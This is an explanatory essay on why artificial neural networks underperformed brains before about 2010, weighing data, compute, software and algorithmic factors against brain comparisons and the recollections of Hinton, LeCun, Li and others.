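# Why artificial neural networks lagged behind biological ones until about 2010, and whether the same explanation fits evolutionary computation

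## The question and the usual answer

An artificial neural network is a program of simple connected units that learns from examples by changing the strengths of its connections. The idea came from the neurons and synapses of animal nervous systems. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of such units in 1943, and by the 1980s researchers had a workable way to train networks with several layers. Yet until about 2010, these programs did far less than brains do. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2018) wrote that anyone before 2010 could quite logically have asked, "Why don't artificial neural networks perform as well as natural ones?" He had a similar question about evolutionary computation, which imitates natural selection but produces far less than nature does, and he thought the same answer might apply.

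Yampolskiy repeated the usual answer: "We have more data, more compute, better software engineering, and a few algorithmic innovations." Zoubin Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering at Cambridge, gave this answer at the 2016 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS). Andreas Stuhlmüller summarized it in a sentence in a blog post about the conference, and Yampolskiy quoted that sentence, breaking off with an ellipsis. The talk was probably Ghahramani's workshop keynote, *History of Bayesian neural networks* (2016), since an attendee's notes, *Post NIPS Reflections* (2016), mention his "historical perspectives" in that workshop. The match is not certain because the workshop book from NIPS (2016) also lists him for a session on data science.

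Three months later, in a lecture at Oxford in March 2017, Ghahramani (2017) gave the list again. He said that the impressive new systems were very similar to the networks of the 1980s and 1990s, and he named what had changed: some innovations in design and training, vastly larger datasets, vastly larger computing resources, and software that made networks easy to train. He also named a fifth change, which is missing from the sentence Yampolskiy quoted. Industry investment and media hype had brought in a huge number of people to try out variations.

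Stuhlmüller's sentence explains why deep learning (the use of networks with many layers) works now and did not work twenty years earlier, but Yampolskiy used it to answer the different question of why artificial networks fell short of natural ones. A program can be much better than its predecessors and still fall far short of a brain, so an answer to Stuhlmüller's question only partly answers Yampolskiy's.

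### How networks learn, and how evolutionary search differs

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through an activation function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ, its output is f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where b is another adjustable number. The sigmoid, long a common choice of f, squeezes any sum into the range between 0 and 1. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and those between input and output are called hidden layers. Ghahramani told his audience that the layers are in a sense a detail, and that the whole network is a function from inputs to outputs with tunable parameters, the weights.

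Training starts from an initial set of weights (the initialisation), usually small random numbers. The program then computes an error by comparing the network's outputs with the right answers, and works out how fast the error would change if each weight changed a little. The list of those rates is the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error: new weight = old weight − step size × rate.

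Backpropagation finds the rate at which the error changes with each weight, working back layer by layer from the output. Suppose a network has one input, one hidden ReLU unit and one output. The input is 1, the first weight is 0.5 and the second is 2, so the hidden unit gives 0.5 and the output is 1. If the right answer is 3, the squared error is 4, and it changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. Multiplying −4 by the hidden unit's value gives the rate for the second weight, −2. Multiplying −4 by the second weight gives the rate for the hidden unit, −8, which is also the rate for the first weight because the input is 1. With a step size of 0.1, the weights become 1.3 and 2.2, the output becomes 2.86, and the error falls to about 0.02. A real network does this for millions of weights, and one backward pass yields all the rates because each layer reuses the numbers from the layer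 above.

Averaging over every example before each step would be slow, so in practice the program estimates the gradient from a small random batch. This is called stochastic gradient descent. According to Oxford lecture slides by ywteh (2019), the computation per step then depends on the size of the batch rather than the size of the dataset.

Some networks build in an assumption about their inputs. A convolutional network applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image, so a 5 by 5 pixel filter needs 25 weights whatever the image size, and the network can recognise a pattern anywhere in an image after learning it in one place. Pretraining also helps, because the network first learns another task, or learns from unlabelled data, and later training then starts from useful weights.

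The examples a network learns from are its training data. Because a large network can simply memorise these, it is judged by its test error, the share of wrong answers on examples held back from training. Image-recognition contests often report top-5 error, which counts the program as right if the correct answer is among its five best guesses. Compute means the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Graphics processors, or GPUs, are chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts the speed of a typical 2010 GPU at about a trillion FLOP per second.

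Evolutionary computation does not use the gradient. The program keeps a population of candidate solutions and scores each with a fitness function. Selection lets the better scorers reproduce, recombination mixes parts of two parents, mutation makes random changes, and the cycle repeats. Genetic algorithms usually evolve a solution to a particular problem, genetic programming evolves programs, and an evolution strategy perturbs a vector of numbers at random and moves it towards the perturbations that scored best. In *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh treats this as ordinary hill climbing described in biological terms. But hill climbing has a fixed objective, while natural evolution seems to be open-ended. It has kept producing new and more complex organisms without settling, and people have this property in mind when they find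 the artificial version disappointing.

### From 1943 to 2012

Frank Rosenblatt's Mark I Perceptron was a physical machine built in the late 1950s with US military money. A 400-pixel camera fed a layer of 512 adjustable weights, which drove eight outputs. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed how few patterns a perceptron with a single layer of weights could recognise. Hidden layers removed that limit, but nobody had an obvious way to tell which of the many weights along a path had caused a mistake. In 1986 a *Nature* article by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams drew wide attention to backpropagation as the solution.

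Neural networks then had a modest success. Bell Labs trained them to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 commercial cheque-reading machines used the technology. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that neural networks, which computer scientists had considered old and discredited in the late 1970s, seemed new and exciting by the mid-1990s but stayed marginal until the 2010s. According to Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, they received less attention than support vector machines, which look for the boundary that separates two classes by the widest margin, and random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. Both methods were more efficient and handled larger problems better.

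GPUs sped up neural networks several years before the networks' reputation improved. *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* dates a nearly twenty-fold speed-up of a neural network algorithm on a GPU to 2004, and speed-ups of as much as 72.6 times, for some algorithms that learn without labels, to 2008. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton recall in *Deep Learning for AI* that in 2009 two graduate students using Nvidia GPUs slightly beat the best published result on TIMIT, a standard set of speech recordings. Essentially the same network beat the best published result in large-vocabulary speech recognition in 2010, and by 2012 Google had a version on Android phones. Also in 2012, a convolutional network called AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The change took about three years, and 2010 is a fair approximate date for it.

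### Four claims that could turn out false

Researchers broadly agree on the answer but not on how many factors it includes. At the same 2016 conference, Andrew Ng credited better hardware, the ability of deep networks to learn effectively from large amounts of data, and training that maps inputs directly to outputs, according to *Highlights of NIPS 2016*. The survey *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) lists three factors. *Deep Learning in Classical and Quantum Physics* (2025) lists five, including cheap labelling of data by workers in developing countries. It counts automatic gradient calculation separately from programming languages, while Bengio and colleagues treat it as part of the software. These lists don't show how much each factor contributed. To find out, one has to ask what would have happened if only that factor had changed, and what would have happened if only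 that factor had been missing.

More data alone would probably not have been enough, since a computer of 1990 could hardly have trained a network of that time on a million labelled photographs. If more data was necessary, the networks of 2012 should do badly on the small collections of 1990. Researchers can check this by training the same network on larger and larger samples and measuring the test error.

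The strong claim about compute is that the old methods were fine and only the machines were too slow. Yampolskiy makes this claim a few paragraphs before he quotes the four factors, citing neural network training as a case of a correct algorithm that lacked the resources to run. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls this the "reductive answer" because it leaves out research. Anyone can now test the claim by running an old network, or a bigger one of the same design, on a new machine. The weaker claim is that compute was a missing factor, and simple arithmetic largely supports it. The thesis *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) estimates that GPU power grew by a factor of 1,000 over ten years. At that rate, a one-week training run would have taken about nineteen years on hardware from a decade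 earlier, too long for anyone to attempt.

Researchers can use an ablation, an experiment that removes one ingredient of a system, to measure what an algorithmic innovation contributed. For example, they could replace the ReLUs in a 2012 network with sigmoids, keep the data and the training budget the same, and see how much worse it performs. They can also measure algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute a newer method needs to reach the same performance. *Deep Learning for AI* describes AlexNet as basically the kind of convolutional network that LeCun's group had been developing for years, with a few novelties. *Dive into Deep Learning* agrees that researchers essentially rediscovered many old methods, but denies that the state of the art is just decades-old algorithms with more resources. Theory also matters, because if there is a mathematical reason why the older deep networks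 could not learn, faster machines would not have made them work, and the strong claim about compute is wrong.

The effect of better software is harder to measure. A network with the same weights gives the same answers whether its author spent a month deriving the gradients by hand or had a library do it in a second, so an ablation that measures test error will find no effect. Better software lets researchers try more ideas in a year and lets more people try them. The claim is therefore a historical one, that the successful designs would have come later if the tools had not improved. The evidence for it is when the tools appeared and who used them, so a tool released after 2012 cannot help explain that year's results.

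The factors are hard to assess one by one because they depend on each other. *Less (Data) Is More* (2019) explains that a deeper network has more parameters to tune, which require more examples, which in turn require more computing power. If a network works only with both a million images and a machine fast enough to train on them, giving a laboratory in 1990 just one of the two would make no difference, so each would look worthless. Removing either one from a laboratory in 2012 would make the network fail, so each would look like the whole explanation. Both experiments are sound, so the share due to data is undefined until someone specifies which experiment they mean.

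Other kinds of evidence only partly avoid this problem. Statistical estimates compare many published systems that differ in size, data and date, but these tend to increase together, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers know what they tried and why they gave up, but one who gave up in 1995 never saw what a machine a thousand times faster would have done. Only comparisons with brains bear directly on the question as Yampolskiy put it, because they measure artificial networks against biological ones instead of against the previous decade's programs.

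Some of the factors credited with neural networks' success were also results of it. Ghahramani's fifth factor, money and people, came largely after the first successes, and *Less (Data) Is More* notes that those successes pushed the market to supply dedicated hardware and software. GPUs before 2012 are a partial exception. Their makers designed them for computer games, so for a while compute grew regardless of whether neural networks worked. That period is about the closest thing in the historical record to a natural experiment for isolating one factor.

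## Measured comparisons of artificial and biological networks

*Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network of 1,256 units trained to read digits on American envelopes. A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons. In 2012, AlexNet had about 650,000 units, which is between the neuron counts of a fruit fly and a honeybee.

| Network | Units or neurons | Connections or synapses | Adjustable weights |
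| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digit network, 1989 | 1,256 | 64,660 | 9,760 |
| AlexNet, 2012 | about 650,000 | about 630 million | about 60 million |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | no comparable count | about 1 trillion | about 1 trillion |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | about 50 million | |
| Honeybee | just under 1 million | perhaps 1 billion | |
| Human | about 86 billion | 100 trillion or more | |

The fly's figures are the most reliable of the biological ones because Dorkenwald and colleagues (2024), in *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, traced the neurons of a whole fly brain in electron-microscope images. The honeybee's neuron count comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, whom Yampolskiy quotes, and its synapse count is a rough guess. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released openly in July 2025, uses about 32 billion of its trillion weights at each step.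 The makers of the leading closed models mostly keep the models' sizes secret.

AlexNet had more than ten times as many connections as a fly's brain, but it could only sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A fly uses its brain to walk, fly, court and find food. The number of connections is therefore a poor guide to ability, partly because a weight in an artificial network is not equivalent to a biological synapse.

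A weight is a single number that normally stays fixed after training, while a synapse releases its chemical signal with some probability and can change in strength within milliseconds or over days. Neurons are also more complicated than artificial units. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) found that a network needed five to eight layers to reproduce the output of one realistically simulated cortical neuron. But weights have some advantages. The 1989 network reused its filters across the image, so it had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 weights, whereas a brain needs a separate synapse for every connection. A second or more typically passes between signals at a synapse, and in that time a chip can reuse a weight many thousands of times.

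### Computing power

Comparing rates of calculation avoids some of these problems. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) started from the retina, nervous tissue whose job engineers had already imitated. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in one patch of the image roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina would therefore take 1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS.

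Moravec's estimate for the human brain works out to 1,000 instructions per second for each of its 100 billion neurons. At that rate, a housefly with 100,000 neurons is equivalent to 100 MIPS. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS, a hundredth of the housefly's figure. Moravec called this "barely insect power". Funding had shrunk and the number of research groups had grown, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

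After 1990 the computing power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec thought that this changed the kind of programs people wrote. At 10 MIPS, programs for reading print relied on hand-built feature detectors. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples. This supports the claim that learning methods needed faster machines, although Moravec chose his examples after the fact.

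The step from retina to brain is the weakest part of Moravec's estimate. He scaled by volume, which gave a factor of 100,000. Scaling by his own neuron counts, 100 million in the retina and 100 billion in the brain, would give a factor of 1,000 and only a million MIPS for the brain. In the retrospective *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls that in the mid-1980s he started from the same figure for the retina, extrapolated by neuron count and got 10 trillion operations per second for the brain, a tenth of his 1998 figure. He also offered the chess machine Deep Blue as a check. It beat Garry Kasparov while running at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. That result fits the estimate only if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess, which Moravec called plausible but did not measure.

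Robin Hanson raised a different problem in the commentaries published with the article (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, 1998). He asked whether progress depended on the median researcher's computer or on the largest computer that any AI researcher could use. If the median mattered, it would make sense to fire most of the researchers and give supercomputers to the rest. By Moravec's own account, large machines went to chess, oil exploration and intelligence work, so for some of those years AI lacked money rather than hardware.

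For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways to estimate the answer. He gave most weight to counting what the brain's parts do. If 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses each handle between 0.1 and 1 nerve impulse per second, and each impulse takes 1 to 100 FLOP to imitate, the total lies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on this and that his choice of experts may have favoured lower figures. *Comments on the singularity is nowhere near*, a reply to the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers, reports that he put the figure at 10²¹ and called that an underestimate. The reply treats the question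 as open.

By Carlsmith's central estimate, a typical GPU of 2010, at a trillion FLOP per second, had about a thousandth of a brain's computing power. By 2020 a $10,000 chip had about a tenth, and the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku had 400 times as much as a brain. But these figures cover only running a finished program, and training takes far more computation. In Carlsmith's example, the image classifier ResNet-152 needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train. The 2010 GPU could have labelled a hundred pictures a second, but training the network would have taken it nearly four months at full speed. A shortage of computing power therefore limited training much more than it limited the use of trained networks.

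That shortage may since have disappeared. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train its largest model, about forty times as much. At the top of Carlsmith's range, the brain's total would still be larger.

### Scores on the same task

Before 2010, scores on vision tests made the gap between artificial and biological vision look smaller than it was. *Why is Real-World Visual Object Recognition Hard?* (Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo, 2008) tested a deliberately simple program that imitated only the first visual area of the cortex, which nobody expects to recognise objects by itself. The program matched or beat the best published systems on Caltech 101, a popular collection of photographs in 101 categories of object. The photographs varied too little,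 since most showed the object large, centred and from a typical angle. Pinto and colleagues then made a test with only two categories, cars and planes, but varied the position, size and angle of the objects. As the variation grew, the program's accuracy fell towards the 50% expected from guessing. People have little trouble with such changes, so part of the progress reported in the 2000s did not address the hard part of the problem.

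*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex for Core Visual Object Recognition* (Cadieu et al., 2014) compared artificial networks with monkeys' brains on a harder test. The researchers showed monkeys 1,960 images of objects from seven categories, in varied positions and poses against unrelated backgrounds. Each image appeared for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, the last of the areas mainly devoted to vision. The researchers measured how well a simple classifier could name the object's category from the recorded activity and from the activity in a network's upper layer, after allowing for noise and the small number of recording sites. Older models did much worse than the cortex, but AlexNet and a 2013 successor came close to it or matched it.

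A network could match the cortex's accuracy and still work quite differently. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins and colleagues, 2014) therefore tested whether networks could predict how strongly each IT site would respond to an image. Across many candidate networks, those that were better at naming objects also predicted the recordings better, although their weights had not been fitted to brain recordings. The best one accounted for about 48.5% of the variation that any model could have explained, a large improvement on earlier models. Both studies showed each image only briefly, which gave the brain little time for further processing, so they compare networks with only part of what vision does.

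The best-known comparison with people tested only two of them. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky et al., 2015) reports that one person practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 others with a top-5 error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. The second person practised on only 100 images and had an error of 12.0% on a smaller sample. The winning network's error fell from 15.3% in 2012 (AlexNet) to 3.6% in 2015, so networks passed the more accurate of the two people in about three years. Many of the categories were dog breeds, though, and a person can see a dog clearly but still get its breed wrong.

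Speech recognition researchers also disagreed about the human error rate. In 2016 a Microsoft team announced that its system had matched professional transcribers, who got 5.9% of words wrong on a standard set of telephone conversations. The next year an IBM team had transcribers work more carefully on the same recordings and measured an error rate of 5.1%. Neither company's system had reached that rate at the time.

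Yampolskiy needed evidence of these kinds in 2018 when he wrote that deep networks "frequently outperform their human counterparts", but he cited only two of his own books for the claim. Elsewhere he cited the papers on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, but as an example of famous software. His claim holds for games such as Go and for sorting photographs into fixed categories, and was arguable for transcribing telephone calls. He called the question resolved, but it was resolved only for particular tasks. In 2018 no single network could do more than a small part of what a person does.

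### What remains of the gap

Networks used to fail on blurred or noisy images that people could still recognize. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of distorted or unusual images. The best models beat the people on most of the sets, after training on 10 to 1,000 times as many images as the roughly one million usually used from ImageNet. The models and the people still got different images wrong, which suggests that they reached similar scores in different ways.

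Deliberate attacks expose a larger weakness. Researchers had found simple strategies that could beat superhuman Go programs but would not fool a strong human player. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tried three defences, including training on the known attacks and changing the network's design. Some defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. A program's average play can therefore be far above the human level while its worst play stays below it.

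The gap on unfamiliar tasks has narrowed quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) released *ARC-AGI-3*, a set of small interactive games without instructions. People can solve all of them, and the best model at release scored 0.50%. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. It scored 99.9% with another harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model. The foundation treats the lower score as the like-for-like one. It is less clear which score is fairer to compare with a person's, since people's own memory isn't counted as outside help.

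Artificial networks still need far more data than biological ones. Children learn a language from fewer than 100 million words (Warstadt and colleagues, 2023, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*). Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than 100,000 times as much. The ratio overstates the difference, because the model also learned other languages, programming, law and medicine, and because a child sees and touches things as well as hearing words. When the BabyLM Challenge limited entrants to 100 million words or fewer, the winning designs outperformed some models trained on trillions of words on its tests. Part of the excess is therefore probably a choice, since text has been cheap and few companies have had a reason to use less of it.

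The difference in energy efficiency depends heavily on the estimate of how much computation the brain performs. A brain runs on about 20 watts. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and draws up to 700 watts. On Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, also 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain is 35 times as efficient as the chip. The chip is more efficient if the true figure is 10¹³, while at 10¹⁷ the brain is 3,500 times as efficient.

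Learning can be compared by energy use, without estimating FLOP. Meta reports 30.8 million hours of H100 time for training the same Llama model, which comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours at full power. A brain uses about 5,000 kilowatt-hours in thirty years, or about 1/4,000 as much. But Moravec pointed out in 1998 that every animal must learn for itself, while a company can train a program once and copy the result to every machine. If the training energy is divided among a few thousand users, each user's share is similar to what one brain uses in thirty years. Running the model takes additional energy.

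### Evolution's head start

One objection to all these figures for data and energy is that natural selection has shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years, while an artificial network usually starts from random weights. On this view, a child's 100 million words are only the last stage of a very long training process.

The size of the genome limits how much a brain can inherit. Moravec notes that an insect's genome, at a few hundred million bits, could specify the connections of each of its hundred thousand neurons. A human genome holds only a few billion bits, far too few to list 100 trillion synapses. A fly may therefore be born with a nearly finished network, while people must inherit mostly general rules for growing and adjusting one. Those rules are closer to a good design and initialisation than to a set of trained weights.

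Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, tested whether selection can produce such a starting point. They briefly trained each network in a population by backpropagation and then scored it, so selection favoured networks that learned well. The best three became parents. Their offspring inherited the weights from before the training, with some random noise added, so nothing a parent had learned passed directly to its offspring.

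One task was to link items with their attributes, for example that a canary can fly. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks still could not do this without further training. With that training, they reached the target in 148 passes through the data, while networks that started from random weights needed 1,597. The other task was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The evolved network kept the pole up for about 5 time steps, no better than an untrained one, while ordinary evolution and ordinary training both reached the maximum of 1,000. Its choices of left or right still agreed with those of the successful networks more often than expected by chance.

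The journal eLife published the work, assessing it as "useful" and its evidence as "incomplete". One reviewer asked for a control in which a network trains a little, receives some noise and trains again, without selection. Without that control, it is hard to tell how much the selection contributed. The same reviewer objected that real evolution prepares an animal for many tasks, whereas these networks evolved and trained on only one. The other reviewer thought that Midler and Vazquez had rediscovered an existing algorithm, and traced the underlying idea to work by Hinton and Nowlan in 1987.

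Evolving the head start in this experiment took 40 million passes through the data (4,000 generations of 100 networks, with 100 passes each) and saved about 1,450 passes at the end. Selection had moved most of the learning to an earlier stage, which a count for a single lifetime leaves out. Pretraining does something similar for a language model, which can often pick up a new task from a few examples afterwards. A fair comparison with a person would set the trillions of words in the model's training against both a childhood and the evolution before it, but nobody has a common unit for the two sides.

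## What the researchers involved said, then and later

Most of the researchers' explanations for the long wait date from after 2012, when the outcome was known. People often remember an argument differently once someone has won it, so the few surviving statements from before 2012 are especially valuable.

### Before 2012

In 1995 Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik, both at Bell Labs, made two bets about neural networks. Jackel headed the group in which Yann LeCun trained networks to read digits, and Vapnik was the leading proponent of support vector machines, the rival method. Jackel bet that by 2000 people would have a theory of why big networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, but he would also win if he found the theory himself. He also bet that by 2005 nobody would be using such networks. These terms come from Geoffrey Hinton, who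 co-wrote the 1986 article on backpropagation and showed the document recording the bets in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*.

Hinton said that both men were wrong, which makes sense if each lost the bet he had proposed. He thought the obstacle had been practical all along, because the computers and datasets weren't big enough. The bets suggest that well-informed people in 1995 saw it differently. At least as Hinton reports them, Jackel and Vapnik argued about whether anyone would ever understand big networks and whether anyone would still want them, not about whether faster machines would help.

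Hinton did mention computer speed before 2012. In a 2006 article in *Science*, he and Ruslan Salakhutdinov discussed deep autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. They wrote that it had been obvious since the 1980s that backpropagation could train these networks, given fast enough computers, big enough datasets and initial weights close enough to a good solution. They said all three conditions were now met. They had met the third themselves, by pretraining the network one layer at a time on unlabelled data.

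A few years later, probably in 2009 or 2010, Hinton argued that computer vision needed unlabelled data. In the abstract of a talk, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, he estimated that the human object recognition system has about a trillion synapses and thought that machines would probably need a similar number of parameters. Nobody could label enough pictures to train that many. A person who received one label every second for thirty years would have about a billion, or one for every thousand parameters. Each label also carries little information. Picking one of 1,000 categories takes about ten bits (2¹⁰ is 1,024), while the picture contains far more.

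Hinton concluded that a network should learn its feature detectors from the pictures alone, as he believed the cortex does, and use the labels only for small adjustments at the end. In a talk at Google that VoiceTube transcribed, he advised against using the labels to design the feature detectors. The abstract describes supporting results from two networks that each learned about 100 million parameters in a few days on GPUs, with far fewer than a million labelled examples, and performed as well as the best systems of the time.

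The arithmetic was right, but networks turned out to need far fewer labels than parameters. AlexNet learned its 60 million weights from 1.2 million labelled images. At ten bits per label, that is a fifth of a bit per weight. AlexNet won without any pretraining on unlabelled images. By 2020 Hinton was calling neural networks "surprisingly good" at coping with little data and huge numbers of parameters, in the interview *AI pioneer Geoff Hinton* (2020), although he added that people were even better.

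### Hinton's changing diagnosis

In the 2012 lecture, Hinton contrasted the popular explanation of why backpropagation had failed in the 1990s with what he then considered the real reasons. The popular explanation was that backpropagation couldn't make good use of several hidden layers, except in convolutional networks, and that support vector machines worked better and required less expertise. *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, the course slides by Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, lists his own reasons. He gave a new list in January 2015, in the slides *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, where he admitted that "we all drew the wrong conclusions about why it failed".

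| | 2012 list | 2015 list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period in question | the 1990s | 1986 |
| Computers | thousands of times too slow | millions of times too slow |
| Labelled datasets | hundreds of times too small | thousands of times too small |
| Initial weights | not sensible | "stupid" |
| Other | networks too small | wrong activation function |

The estimated shortage of computing power is a thousand times larger in the later list, partly because that list starts from an earlier date. By Moravec's figures, the power available to AI programs rose 500-fold between 1990 and 1998. The estimates also depend on which later success is used for comparison, and by 2015 Hinton was describing networks that translated between languages. The 2012 figure for data does fit one comparison, since the ImageNet contest supplied 1.2 million training images, about 170 times the roughly 7,000 digits that LeCun's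 group had at Bell Labs.

Hinton's view of pretraining changed more. In his 2015 slides, he wrote that a network doesn't need it for the optimisation to work, and that it helps mainly when labels are few compared with parameters. LeCun gave a similar account in 2026, telling Tom Mitchell on the podcast *Machine Learning* that he, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Ng's group had all been "obsessed" with learning from unlabelled data because they thought very deep networks couldn't be trained otherwise. ReLUs, proper normalisation (keeping the numbers inside the network in a suitable range) and a few other tricks turned out to be enough.

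Their mistake is understandable. In 2009, Hinton's students beat the best TIMIT speech result with a pretrained network, which had an error rate of 23.0% against 24.4%. This showed that a pretrained network could beat the record, but not that it needed the pretraining to do so. Testing that required training a similar network without pretraining and with a better initialisation and activation function. Hinton knew better than almost anyone what researchers had tried, but he still picked the wrong missing ingredient because he hadn't seen that experiment. His later lists call for the same caution until ablations confirm them.

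By 2022 he was giving most of the credit to scale. He told VentureBeat that deep learning's progress was "all on the back of the progress in computer hardware". A remark to a journalist doesn't retract the other items on his lists, but this one differs greatly from his argument of about 2009.

Hinton revised another diagnosis. In an oral history recorded by Galanos (2024), he said that for many years people had assumed that backpropagation would get trapped in local optima, which are sets of weights that no small change can improve, although better ones exist elsewhere. He said nobody had checked whether the networks were really trapped, and he called the belief a myth that had persisted in symbolic AI, the rival tradition of programming with explicit rules and symbols. But Hinton was still teaching it himself in 2012, when he and colleagues listed poor local optima among the faults of backpropagation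 in their slides and described them as far from optimal for deep networks.

Accounts of what people did are safer evidence. Hinton says in *The ups and downs of back propagation* that he, Rumelhart and Williams worked out backpropagation in 1981, tried it on one problem, got poor results and dropped it. In 1985 he tried again and found it worked pretty well. Slow computers alone don't explain the four-year delay.

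### Machines, data and fashion

People outside Hinton's circle also blamed slow machines. Danny Hillis founded Thinking Machines in 1983 to build computers with many processors working at once, and he had neural networks in mind. In Web of Stories' *Proving Amdahl's Law wrong*, recorded in 2016, he recalled that some customers tried neural networks, but the machines were "thousands of times too slow to really make it work". He thought that the systems of 2016 used pretty much the same algorithms, and that he had been off by a factor of "a thousand, maybe a million". Hinton had given the lower figure in 2012 and the higher one in 2015. Hillis's estimate isn't fully independent support, because he spoke after both of Hinton's lists had appeared and may have heard such numbers from others.

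Patrick Winston, a professor of AI at MIT, said in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains* (Wenz, 2017) that there had been no impressive results "until computers grew up". His 1977 textbook, quoted in Hinton's course slides, had compared faith in erratic, probabilistic neurons to the ancient belief that deep thoughts came from the gods. He thought more randomness in the neurons was more likely to be the drunk's problem than the genius's advantage. Faster computers would not have answered this objection, because it was to the idea itself.

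In the 1960s, the lack of a way to train several layers held neural networks back more than slow hardware did. Nils Nilsson, who worked on AI at the time, told Wenz that this lack was the main reason interest in neural networks faded. LeCun explains that researchers hadn't found a method because the units of that period were usually either on or off, so a small change in a weight normally had no effect on the output, and there was no gradient to follow. The claim that the old algorithms only needed faster machines can therefore apply only from the 1980s onwards.

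LeCun disagrees with Hinton about the 1990s. In his interview with Mitchell he said that neural networks had worked very well, and that researchers dropped them because the theory was unsatisfactory. They preferred methods they could analyse, such as support vector machines, and neural networks became a "topic of mockery". LeCun himself stopped working on them in 1996 because AT&T had split up and the part that sold the cheque readers had gone elsewhere. He returned to them in 2002. When he and his colleagues proposed a workshop on deep learning at the 2007 NIPS conference, the organisers refused, so the group held an unofficial one, which hundreds of people attended.

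LeCun and Hinton may have been thinking of different tasks. Networks of the 1990s read digits well, but according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, they did badly on larger and more complex images. Prejudice can explain why few people kept working on the larger images, but not why those who tried had poor results. The prejudice persisted even after results improved. In 2011 LeCun submitted a paper on a network that labelled every pixel of an image and ran fifty times faster than the next best method. All three reviewers rejected it, and he recalls one of them asking why anyone would learn features that could be designed by hand.

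The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of the ImageNet collection, met similar skepticism about data. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data," she said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI. A mentor told her in 2007 that she had taken the idea much too far. She now describes 2012 as the moment when neural networks, big data and GPU computing first came together, though her team hardly thought about neural networks while building the collection.

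Li's recollections also show how hindsight can make researchers sound more certain than they were. In 2022 she told VentureBeat that her team had believed its hypothesis was right. In the same article, LeCun said he'd had very little doubt, and Hinton said he had always known the revolution was coming. Li describes more doubt in her memoir. Support vector machines won the first two ImageNet contests with only small improvements, and after the second she began to wonder if she had lost her bet. She was incredulous when a neural network won the third, because she had thought of such networks as museum pieces.

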